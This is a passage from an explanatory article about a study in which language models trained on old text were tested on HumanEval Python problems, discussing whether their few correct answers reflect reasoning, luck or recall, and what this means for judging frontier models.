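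The researchers gave a series of such models problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Each prompt also contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. For comparison, the researchers tested models of the same design that they had trained on modern web pages, which include code.

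The older-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with more training. Levine and colleagues report that every correct answer was either a single line of code, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a function to decode it. The model copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

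The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but it could also have been a lucky edit. With 100 attempts per problem, a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. The number of successful attempts and the kinds of edit in the unsuccessful ones would help show whether the model chose the minus sign for a reason.

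Recall is very unlikely to explain these answers, although the training data were not perfectly clean. They included some later text, and the 13-billion-weight model could give details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Modern introductions to old books could account for those details, but they would be very unlikely to teach a model Python. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a language model that has not learned to program can extend a pattern in code from a few examples.

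A later version, *talkie-1930-coder*, no longer tests this because it had learned from a large amount of modern code before it was evaluated. A model card describes further training on 100,000 records of agents doing modern programming tasks, after which the model solved 4.5 per cent of 446 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

These results are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far more capable and learned to program from enormous amounts of code. Training a model only on old text removes the answers to programming tests, but also nearly everything from which it could learn to program. The gap between talkie and its modern counterpart therefore reflects both recall and programming skill, and can't be used to estimate how much a leading model depends on either.
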